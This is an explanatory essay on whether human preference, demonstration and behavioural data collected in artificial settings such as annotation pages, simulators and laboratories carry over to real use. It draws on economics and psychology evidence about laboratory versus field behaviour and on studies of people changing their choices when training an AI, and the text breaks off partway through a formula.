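# Ecological validity of human data collected in artificial settings for training AI

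## What is ecological validity, and which human data does AI learn from?

Ecological validity is the degree to which people's behaviour in a data-collection setting matches their behaviour in the setting of interest. Psychologists have argued about it for decades because much of their evidence comes from laboratories, while most of the behaviour they want to explain happens elsewhere. The same question now arises in AI. Developers train AI systems on human judgements and actions, and they collect much of this data in artificial settings, which are situations created to produce data, such as an annotation interface, a driving simulator or a laboratory task. People later use these systems for their own purposes, in what AI developers call deployment and psychologists call the field.

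An annotator (a person recruited to judge, label or write material for training an AI) might be shown a question about whether two medicines are safe together, with two candidate answers side by side on a web page. The annotator picks the better answer and moves on to the next item, having neither written the question nor planned to take the medicines. A user who asks the same question has a headache, sees only one answer, and must decide whether to take the tablet. Whether the two would judge an answer alike is an unsettled empirical question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, lists among the field's open questions whether preferences collected in a professional setting transfer to users.

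### Preferences, demonstrations and recorded behaviour

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI outputs a person chose or rated higher. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, fairly accurately call such datasets "survey-like". Their own dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) shows what a typical comparison page looks like, though it was used to evaluate a model, not to train one. In that study, 100 university students each saw a question from a discussion platform with two answers in random order, and said which they would "prefer to like or endorse". Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred output is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly discard this detail and keep only which output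 was preferred.

Much of this is contract work, and a small contract costs around half a million dollars. According to Lambert, the developer and a data vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The vendor's workers then deliver comparisons in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. An annotator's choice is therefore partly an opinion and partly work done to a specification, and Lambert leaves open whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

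A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, which developers train an AI to imitate. For a language model, it can be a written answer to a prompt, which the model learns to predict word by word. People once wrote most of these answers, but answers from stronger AI models have largely replaced theirs, except on some of the hardest problems. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though. In robotics and driving, a demonstration is a series of movements. Someone steers a simulated car or moves a robot arm by remote control, and the recording pairs what they could see at each moment with what they did next.

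The Wizard of Oz method is an older way of collecting demonstrations for systems that take instructions in ordinary language, in which a hidden person plays the machine. A user types a request, the "wizard" turns it into a database query or a command, and a model then learns to predict the wizard's actions from the conversation. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) recommends the method, provided that the user is someone who would really want the finished system. Either the user or the wizard may behave oddly. Users adjust their language to whoever they think is listening, so it can matter whether they believe they are talking to a machine.

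Recorded behaviour is what people did when nobody was offering it as an example to copy, such as choices between gambles in an economics experiment, a pedestrian's path across a junction, or clicks on a page. It is used to train models of people. When an AI system starts from such a model to predict, interpret or work with someone, the model is its human-behaviour prior. The same data can serve as a demonstration or as a behavioural record. For example, a log of braking can teach a car how to brake, or when to expect the driver in front to brake. Developers need good driving for the first use and typical driving, including mistakes, for the second. A simulator that makes everyone drive a little more carefully could therefore improve the data as a demonstration but make it less accurate as a record of typical driving.

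### How a reward model works

A choice between two answers doesn't directly show a model how to write a third, so preferences need an extra step before developers can train a model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect preferences, and use them to train a reward model that scores outputs. They then train the language model to give answers that score higher.

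The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Annotators never supply that number. They supply choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula above assumes that each answer has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An answer twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two times in three. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, gives the formula. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while a one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance of winning and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change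 no prediction.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores on the recorded pairs so that the choices people made become more probable. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scores the chosen answer two points below, the penalty is about 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is built to score answers that no person has read, because the language model will produce far more answers in training than any workforce could compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that the comparisons do not fully determine the scores outside the cases they cover.

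The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the annotator's instructions, pay or hurry. If something about the annotation page regularly tips choices towards one sort of answer, the fitted score includes that influence as if it were a quality of the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions for similar reasons against treating preferences as ground truth. Annotators judge answers under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that happens to be wrong.

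### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of the world that the cue helps to predict. For example, the darkness of a cloud has high ecological validity for rain if dark clouds usually bring rain. This original meaning had nothing to do with whether an experiment was lifelike. Brunswik also wanted experiments to resemble real life, but he called his method for achieving this "representative design", which means sampling the situations in an experiment as carefully as the people.

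Later psychologists conflated the two. By the 1970s, "ecological validity" roughly meant likeness to everyday life, and critics of laboratory research complained that experiments lacked it. Hammond (1998), a psychologist who had spent his career developing Brunswik's ideas, objected strongly to this usage in *Representative Design*. He blamed it on an unknown person who had used the term casually some 25 years earlier, and called the "real world" an absurd concept. He also found it ironic that psychologists who had ignored representative design were now demanding it under the wrong name. Kihlstrom (2021), however, considers both uses legitimate in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. He credits the newer sense to Martin Orne, who studied how experiments influence their participants.

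Hammond's other complaint, that "real world" doesn't refer to anything specific, matters more than the quarrel over the word. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) build on it in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, going back to a dispute at the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike had shut hungry cats in boxes to see how they learned to escape, and Wesley Mills protested that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had pointed to no concrete fault in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike and think much current talk about ecological validity repeats Mills's mistake. They advise researchers to name the activity they are studying, such as how people look at each other while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, instead of calling it "real-world social attention",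 and then to find out what the cases have in common. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be something like "programmers fixing their own code before a deadline", which researchers can at least observe.

Engineers have the same trouble with the term. In *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025) examined 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. Of these, 44 never used it in the body, and another 37 used it without defining it. They would replace it with two terms: mundane realism, which is how closely an experiment's conditions resemble everyday ones; and external validity, the wider question of whether a result holds for other people, settings, tasks, measures and times. They worry that using one term for both encourages people to assume that a realistic setting guarantees a valid result.

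That worry seems justified, and it is a reason to define ecological validity by what people do rather than how the setting looks. By that definition, a bare web page can have high ecological validity if people choose there as they would in their own work, while an expensive simulator can have low validity.

### Four ways in which settings differ

The setting in which a dataset is collected can differ from deployment in four respects: the people, the cases, the circumstances and the measure. Psychologists have used similar lists. Holleman and colleagues discuss one that covers the stimuli, the response and the research context. In acoustics, *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* also lists the participants.

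The people are those who supply the judgements or actions, and the cases are what they respond to. In preference data, a case includes both the prompt and the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but if the model that drafts the candidates writes only secular replies, the data won't show this difference, however many comparisons people make.

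Circumstances are everything around the case, including the instructions, payment, time, who is watching, what depends on the outcome, and whether the question is the person's own. The measure is what the system records as the response, such as a forced choice between two answers. A user in deployment may instead follow the advice, rewrite it, ask again or close the window, and none of these is quite the same as preferring one answer to the other.

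Data collected in artificial settings usually differs from data from real use in several ways at once. De Vries and colleagues, who applied the term "ecological validity" to datasets for language interfaces, describe a large collection of questions about photographs. Its makers cited helping visually impaired people as one motive, but sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions, under instructions to stump a "smart robot". When another project gathered questions from blind people about their own phone pictures, the pictures were often blurred or badly aimed, and about a fifth of the questions required reading text. The people, cases and circumstances all differed between the two projects, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed to the differences in the data.

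*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to factual errors, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its participants were paid crowdworkers standing in for students preparing for an exam. Many such workers differ from students in having long experience with AI evaluation tasks. Their circumstances also differ because they have a financial incentive to pay attention, and a more representative sample of workers would not remove that incentive.

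### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning researchers distinguish two ways in which data from one setting can mislead about another. In covariate shift, the mix of people or cases differs between the settings, but people respond to each case in the same way. For example, annotators see mostly trivia and users mostly ask about code, but anyone shown a given question would pick the same answer in either setting. In concept shift, the same people respond differently to the same case because the setting has changed. For example, a nurse prefers a long, thorough answer when annotating but a two-line answer during a night shift.

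Differences in people and cases tend to produce covariate shift, at least where someone has recorded the features that matter. Developers can correct it fairly mechanically. If questions about code are rare in the training data but common in use, they can collect more of them or give the existing ones more weight. Reweighting fails when a kind of case is missing altogether, but developers can look for such gaps.

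Concept shift comes mostly from circumstances and measures, and it is harder to deal with because more data of the same kind does not reveal it. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 70 per cent of the time, but the same people would choose it 40 per cent of the time when working on problems of their own. Increasing the sample from a thousand comparisons to a hundred thousand would narrow the margin of error from about three points to a third of a point, but the estimate would still be about thirty points too high for deployment. Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the same dataset, which does not reveal the gap either, because those comparisons were collected in the same way. A reward model that had learned the annotators' preference for longer answers would score well. Developers can measure the gap only if they also have a record of what people choose when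 working on their own problems, ideally the same people's choices on the same cases.

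## How well do laboratory findings in psychology and economics hold in the field?

Economists and psychologists have many records of how people behave both in artificial settings and outside them, sometimes with the same people in both. AI developers mostly lack such records. On the whole, laboratory experiments are a fairly good guide to what changes people's behaviour but a poor guide to what a particular person will do. Both sides of the long dispute over whether laboratory findings hold in the field can therefore cite good evidence.

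The dispute in economics intensified when Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, questioned research on "social preferences", which are people's concern for fairness and for the welfare of others. Economists usually measure these preferences with games played for small sums of money. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives perhaps $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. More than 60 per cent of players usually give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. But Levitt and List note that people outside laboratories rarely receive anonymous envelopes of cash.

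### Levitt and List's model

Levitt and List start from the idea that people weigh money against doing the right thing. They write the utility of an action, meaning how attractive it is to the person choosing, as the sum of a moral term and a wealth term:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely other people scrutinise it. W is the action's effect on the person's wealth. M is its moral cost or benefit, which becomes more negative when the action does more harm to others, breaks a stronger norm or is more closely scrutinised. The person chooses the action with the highest total of W and M. Norms and scrutiny appear only in M, so they can change what people do without changing what each action earns.

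Levitt and List leave the exact form of M open, but a simple version shows how the predictions arise. Suppose a player in the dictator game keeps a share a of v dollars, so that W = va, and that keeping the money has a moral cost of ca², where c grows with norms and scrutiny. Then va − ca² is highest when a = v/(2c). With $10 at stake and c at 10, the player keeps half and gives away $5. If weaker scrutiny lowers c to 6.25, the same player keeps 80 per cent and gives $2. If c is 5 or less, the player gives nothing. The player's values are the same throughout, but an economist who saw only the first game would greatly overestimate how much the player gives when less closely watched.

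Higher stakes are more complicated because they affect both terms. If the sum rises from $10 to $100, selfishness pays ten times as much, but it also costs the other player more, so c should rise too. The player keeps the same share as before if c also rises tenfold, and a larger share if c rises by less. Levitt and List expect that money will usually matter more relative to c as stakes rise, though they accept that it need not.

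The evidence on stakes only partly fits this. In one experiment they cite, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 per cent of the sum to 20 per cent. In the simple version above, that would mean the moral cost rose about seven and a half times while the money rose tenfold. But another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40, and a third found that fairness still played an important role when the stakes were high.

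Under the model, a laboratory can understate how well people behave as well as overstate it. Outside the laboratory, someone whose children are watching, or who is on television, may be under closer scrutiny than any experimenter could provide. When a choice has no moral side, such as one between a stock fund and a bond fund, M drops out and this source of error disappears.

### Card dealers, fruit pickers and donors

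List tested how scrutiny affects dealers in sports cards. A card's value depends on small flaws that most buyers can't see. In the laboratory, buyers offered dealers a price and the dealers chose the quality of the card to hand over. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to a card show to make similar offers to dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. These dealers rewarded higher offers only when their reputation was at risk. When they believed that a buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, they gave hardly any extra quality for a higher price.

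Levitt and List found the same pattern in a study of a British fruit farm that paid workers according to how they compared with one another, so each person's hard work reduced the others' pay. Workers held back when they could see each other working, but not when they couldn't, so their restraint wasn't real altruism.

Evidence about donations is a little weaker. Benz and Meier compared what University of Zurich students gave to two social funds in an experiment with what they gave to the same funds in ordinary life. Students who gave nothing in the two years after the experiment had given more than half of their money during it. However, the experimenters had supplied that money, and people may give more freely from a windfall than from their own savings, even when nobody is watching.

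Laboratory results also depend on who agrees to take part. Some card dealers refused List's invitation to the laboratory but later took part in the card-show experiment without knowing it. They were less generous there than the dealers who had accepted, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A larger study of 892 economics students by Slonim and colleagues found that those who signed up for a laboratory experiment had less money to spend, worked fewer hours and volunteered more often than those who didn't. Annotators also choose to sign up for their work, so developers should expect them to differ from people who don't, though not necessarily in the same ways.

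### The dispute with Camerer

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises the economist Colin Camerer's detailed reply to Levitt and List. Research-ethics rules in the United States usually require participants to know they are being observed, but an experimenter can change almost everything else about a laboratory to match a particular field setting. Camerer found no replicated evidence that laboratory results fail to generalise when experimenters deliberately match the two settings closely.

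He also denied that laboratory results should be judged against the field. On what he called the policy view, an experiment is useful if it forecasts what will happen in some target setting. On the scientific view, which he preferred, every empirical study adds evidence about how economic factors influence behaviour in general (quoted in Kremer, 2024, *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*). On this view, a card show is one more setting with its own peculiarities. Levitt and List agree that results from card traders or sumo wrestlers do not automatically apply to other people.

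Camerer also reanalysed the card dealers' data, using different statistical tests and concentrating on the part he considered the closest match between laboratory and field. Some of the differences became only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, replied that he had discarded hundreds of observations. These included dealings from before anyone had announced a grading service for the cards, when neither local nor visiting dealers rewarded higher offers. Camerer had noticed that dealers were more generous in some field conditions than in the laboratory, but reputation mattered in those conditions, so List's explanation also predicts this.

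Al-Ubaydli and List seem to have the stronger argument about the cards. Camerer's wider claim is hard to test, because whenever a laboratory result fails in the field, a defender can answer that the two settings were not matched closely enough. The two sides sometimes interpret the same result in opposite ways. Gneezy and List hired people for six hours' work and gave some of them an unexpected gift. Those who received it worked harder at first, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth hour. Camerer counted the first hour as a success for laboratory experiments, which typically last about an hour and find that gifts increase effort. Al-Ubaydli and List saw a failure over the whole day, which mattered to them because economists had used those experiments to explain wages and unemployment.

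Al-Ubaydli and List also explain how the choice between laboratory and field evidence depends on how far results carry over. If results carry over to very different settings, neither kind of experiment has a general advantage. If they carry over only to similar settings, field experiments are more useful, because the settings most like a natural one are also natural. If they don't carry over at all, a field experiment still provides evidence about one natural setting. The middle assumption seems the most plausible for AI data, but it also means that field data apply only to similar settings. Records of programmers using an assistant at work may be a poor guide to how nurses would use one, even if they are a good guide to other programmers.

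Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute is misplaced, because most experimenters want to know the direction of an effect, not its size. They write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is what the experimenter changes and the other Xs are everything else that matters, such as stakes and scrutiny. For the size of an effect to carry over, the influence of X₁ must not depend on the other Xs, and Y must change linearly with X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to keep moving the same way as X₁ increases, whatever the values of the other Xs. For example, students and oil executives may overbid by different amounts in an auction, but more information about the item's value should reduce overbidding in both groups.

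However, laboratory findings do not always predict even the direction of an effect in the field. Rondeau and List found little evidence in the laboratory that announcing a large initial donation increased the total a fundraiser collected, but it worked well when they tried it in a real appeal to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental charity.

### Comparing many findings at once

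Individual cases like these can support either side, so several researchers have collected large numbers of them. Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman did so for psychology in 1999. They found 21 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, that reported laboratory and field results separately. These gave them 38 pairs of effects, on subjects including aggression, leadership and memory. They expressed each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Across the 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

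That correlation is strong, but individual effects can still differ greatly between the laboratory and the field. Anonymity increased aggression by a similar amount in both, 0.57 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field, but the effect of violent media on aggression was 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.42 in the field. Ingratiating behaviour improved people's evaluations of a person by 0.38 in university studies but slightly worsened them elsewhere (−0.07), a difference that may also apply when annotators rate a flattering chatbot. A correlation also doesn't reveal proportional errors. It would be a perfect 1 even if every laboratory effect were exactly twice as large as its counterpart in the field.

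Greg Mitchell repeated the comparison in 2012 with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The British Psychological Society reported an overall correlation of 0.71, almost the same as before. But 30 of the 217 effects, or 14 per cent, changed sign between the laboratory and the field, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. In these cases, something that helped in one setting did harm in the other, or a difference between groups reversed.

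The branches of psychology differed considerably. Another account by the British Psychological Society gives a correlation of 0.89 for occupational psychology, the study of people at work, where only two of 71 effects changed sign. The correlation for social psychology was 0.53, partly because its laboratory effects were more often small, and small effects change sign more easily. Differences between men and women carried over especially badly. In the earlier collection, women were slightly more helpful than men in laboratories but less helpful than men in the field.

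AI preference data falls somewhere between occupational and social psychology. Judging whether code works is like a task in occupational psychology, while judging whether a reply is kind or condescending is more like one in social psychology. It would be reasonable to trust annotators' choices about code more, although Mitchell's table has no figure for either kind of judgment because his studies were not about AI.

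Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed political science and economics experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field. The 21 pairs of effects had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.73, so the treatments that worked best in the laboratory also tended to work best in the field. Because small experiments give noisy estimates, which usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, Coppock and Green also calculated an ordinary correlation that allowed for this noise. They reported 0.80, but Coppock later found mistakes in the calculation and reduced it to 0.73 in *Errata*, so noise accounts for less of the mismatch than the article suggested.

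Laboratory and field studies sometimes agree even on the size of an effect. Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?* describes how Herbst and Mas compared 11 experiments with 23 observational studies of real workplaces to see whether productive workers make their colleagues more productive. In the experiments, a worker's output rose by about 0.15 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in a co-worker's output, and the observational studies found nearly the same effect.

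All these averages probably overstate somewhat how well laboratory findings hold in the field. Researchers write meta-analyses mainly about subjects that have produced a steady run of results, which favours robust effects. Coppock and Green warn that researchers choose ad hoc which laboratory and field studies to pair, and that journals publish results selectively. A team that finds a puzzling mismatch between its two experiments may decide that they were never comparable and leave one out. Flaws in field studies can also produce disagreements that the laboratory didn't cause, which biases the averages the other way, but it is hard to say how far these biases cancel out.

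### Predicting what a person will do

For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week at the London School of Economics. In the second session, participants played seven games for money, including dictator games and others that measure trust and cooperation. In the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left the laboratory one at a time. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them to do one of five things: help carry two boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research fund.

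Choices in the games hardly predicted behaviour outside them. Of 48 correlations between the two, one was statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. People had not simply played at random, because their choices in different games were mostly related to each other. Someone who was generous in one game, for example, tended to be generous in the next.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The request to carry boxes was also a poor test because 88 per cent of people agreed, which left little variation to predict. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which is better evidence on this point.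 It found that 39.7 per cent of the correlations between behaviour in games and in the field were significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that the games account for about 2 per cent of the variation in field behaviour. The true correlation is even lower if researchers have been more likely to publish positive results, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez suspect.

The artificial setting may not be the only reason laboratory choices predict behavior in the field poorly. Levitt and List cite research from 1928 which found that the people who cheat in one situation are not the people who cheat in another. Similarly, one charitable act in the street might not predict another very well. To judge how poorly a laboratory choice predicts behavior, researchers would need to compare it with a single choice from ordinary life, not with perfect prediction.

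### Effects and individuals

The correlations of about 0.7 and 0.14 can both be right because the first compares the effects of treatments and the second compares the behavior of individuals. Suppose Ana gives $5 in a laboratory game and nothing to a collector in the street, while Ben gives $1 in the game and $4 in the street. Hearing about other people's donations makes each of them give $1 more in both places. An experimenter would find the same $1 effect in the laboratory and the street, but would be wrong to conclude from the game that Ana is more generous than Ben in the street.

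Anderson, Mitchell, and Coppock and Green all compared effects, so each point on their graphs is a research topic or a treatment, while in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's work each point is a person. Neither kind of correlation measures the average amount that people give, which for Ana and Ben is $3 in the game and $2 in the street. Levitt and List's complaint was largely about such averages, and their evidence from card dealers and donors is directly relevant to it.

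List studied sellers in an open-air market who had secretly agreed to keep their prices up, and recorded how often they broke the agreement. An abstract laboratory game with neutral instructions gave a closer estimate of the overall rate of cheating than the experiments that looked more like the market. But the abstract game was of little use for predicting which of 17 sellers would cheat, and their behaviour in experiments with more realistic context was the best guide. With only 17 sellers, this result is suggestive at most, but it is a good reason to ask what a dataset is for before asking whether it is realistic enough.

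Developers train an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices of many annotators, so the main requirement is that features of an answer, such as its accuracy or length, affect people's choices similarly outside the annotation setting. Differences between individuals, such as who most enjoys long answers, need not carry over. The meta-analyses are therefore the more relevant evidence here, and they are fairly encouraging about whether effects keep the same direction in the field.

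A reward model has to get the sizes of effects right as well as their directions, because it trades one feature against another. Suppose annotators and users both like accuracy and detail, but annotators give detail more weight. Both effects have the right direction, but the reward model may still score a long answer with a mistake above a short correct one that users would prefer. Kessler and Vesterlund defend laboratory experiments only on the direction of effects, so their defence doesn't cover reward models. When developers use one person's comparisons to adapt an assistant to that person, they also rely on that person's preferences being the same in the comparison task and at work. The correlation of 0.14 comes from games about generosity and may not apply to tastes in writing, but it should make developers cautious about that assumption.

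Demonstrations are closer to the individual case, because the AI copies the recorded action itself. Pooling demonstrations from many people helps if some are too careful in the simulator and others too careless, but not if the setting pushes everyone the same way, as the laboratory did with the card dealers.

Depending on the model they are building, developers who train on behaviour recorded in a laboratory may need average effects to hold in the field, or they may need to predict what a particular person will do there. Forecasting how shoppers in general will react to a price rise requires the average effect to hold, whereas a household robot has to predict whether its own owner will step aside.

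### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Some psychologists reject the demand for realism altogether. Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many experimenters never intend to generalise from the laboratory to everyday life. They may want to know whether something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. They may show that an effect is powerful by producing it in conditions that ought to prevent it. Or they may create conditions that have no counterpart in ordinary life, because they can't otherwise separate causes that usually occur together.

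In one memory experiment, people studied lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. They remembered more of the words if their heads were back in the box when they tried to recall them. The setup was nothing like everyday learning, but it tested the idea that people remember best in surroundings like those in which they learned. That idea also held outside the laboratory when other researchers tested it with scuba divers, who recalled words better underwater if they had learned them there.

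Mook's argument is sound for experiments of this kind, and it supports Camerer's scientific view, but it does little to justify training AI on data from artificial settings. An experimenter testing a theory can discard the particulars, such as the number of words recalled or the colour of the lights, and keep the general principle, whereas a model that learns by imitation also learns the particulars, as does a reward model fitted to annotators' choices. Ordinary training does not separate behaviour that reflects a general principle from behaviour caused by the artificial setting.

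The defence does apply when researchers use laboratory data to test a theory and then base the AI on that theory. For example, they might use artificial choices between gambles to find out whether people feel losses more keenly than gains, and then estimate from everyday decisions how much more keenly. The model would take its form from the experiment and its parameter values from the field. When developers train directly on the laboratory choices, the parameter values come from the laboratory too.

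## How do being observed and having nothing at stake change what people do?

Annotators know that a developer will use their choices to train an AI, and the results rarely affect them. People who use an AI for their own purposes are mostly thinking about their own problem, and they face the consequences if they act on a bad answer. Either difference could cause concept shift, in which the same person responds differently to the same case. Researchers have directly tested the effect of knowing about the training by telling some people, but not others, that their choices would train an AI.

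### Teaching an AI to bargain

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People tend to reject offers of less than about 30 per cent, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money, so the game is a standard measure of how much people will give up to reject an unfair offer.

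Treiman and colleagues recruited participants online, and each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. One group learned that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session with larger bonuses. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round, but nobody told them how the AI would learn. The control group heard nothing about training.

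The 110 people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the 103 people in the control group. The difference, calculated from the test statistics, was roughly 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated fair offers alike, and whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

People training the AI may have rejected more unfair offers out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the later session. In a second experiment with 335 people, Treiman and colleagues told some participants that only other people would face the AI they trained. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both also accepted slightly fewer fair offers this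 time, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4.

Fairness cost the participants very little. In the first two experiments, people received only 5 per cent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. If all six amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents in total. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a press release from WashU, the researchers' university, puts the cost higher, at "a few bucks".

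Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were involved, and earlier experiments found that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. Their study is therefore weak evidence that people would make real sacrifices to improve an AI. But the small sums make the study more relevant to predicting what annotators do, because an annotator gives up nothing by choosing the answer an AI ought to give over the one they would personally find useful.

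### Why people changed, and for how long

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In all five, people who believed they were training an AI changed their choices to make it fairer. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the effect remained when the researchers removed a webcam icon. This helps narrow down the reason, because the icon might have made people feel watched, and so behave better whether or not an AI was learning from them.

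TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would ever face the AI they trained. They still rejected more unfair offers. This is hard to explain as a calculated attempt to help someone, because no participant stood to benefit. Kool suggested to WashU that being told about the training may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences.

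The change also outlasted the training. Participants came back two or three days after a first session of about five minutes, and the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept rejecting more unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues attribute to habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have persuaded them that unfair offers deserve rejection. A developer therefore can't find out how annotators would choose outside training by asking the same people again a few days later. It would be safer to record their ordinary choices before training, or to use a separate group.

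Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the game so that selfishness and fairness required opposite choices. The AI would learn to respond to offers, and in a later session either the participants themselves or other people would make offers to it. Participants who expected to make those offers could profit from accepting unfair ones, first by taking the money and later by facing an AI that had learned to accept very low offers. In three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers.

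Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence against careful profit-seeking, but it is weaker evidence of intuition, because someone could reject the same offers after thinking hard about what an AI should learn and deciding that it should stand up to unfair treatment.

If people choose what they think an AI should learn, their choices may be a better guide to how the AI should behave than to how people behave. In a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article that GovTech republished, Treiman gave the example of someone who might drive with special care because the recording will train a self-driving car. Drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, so a car that learned only from careful driving might be dangerous there.

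### Beliefs about the AI

People who know they are training an AI may also take into account what they think it can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if annotators choose it because they overestimate the car, they may train the car to take a road it can't handle.

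To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars followed the same route and drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. One group first watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups knew that their preferences were meant to improve a self-driving car.

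People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who saw the safe video (p = 0.015). The difference was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs of one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

The evidence is fairly fragile. Of 259 recruits, only 146 passed the quality checks, one of which required them to strongly prefer a car that drove normally to one that hit a guardrail. The researchers then randomly dropped eight people to leave 46 in each group, and analysed only answers marked as extremely confident. It is unclear whether beliefs would have the same effect on the less confident answers that an ordinary preference dataset may include.

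It is also unclear whether beliefs about the car caused the difference. The language model GPT-4 did rate comments by people who had seen the crash as more critical of the car's abilities. But seeing the crash might also have made people more worried about road safety in general, or led them to think the researchers wanted cautious answers.

Dandekar and colleagues also calculated how much an annotator's mistaken belief could harm the trained system:

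J(trained) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

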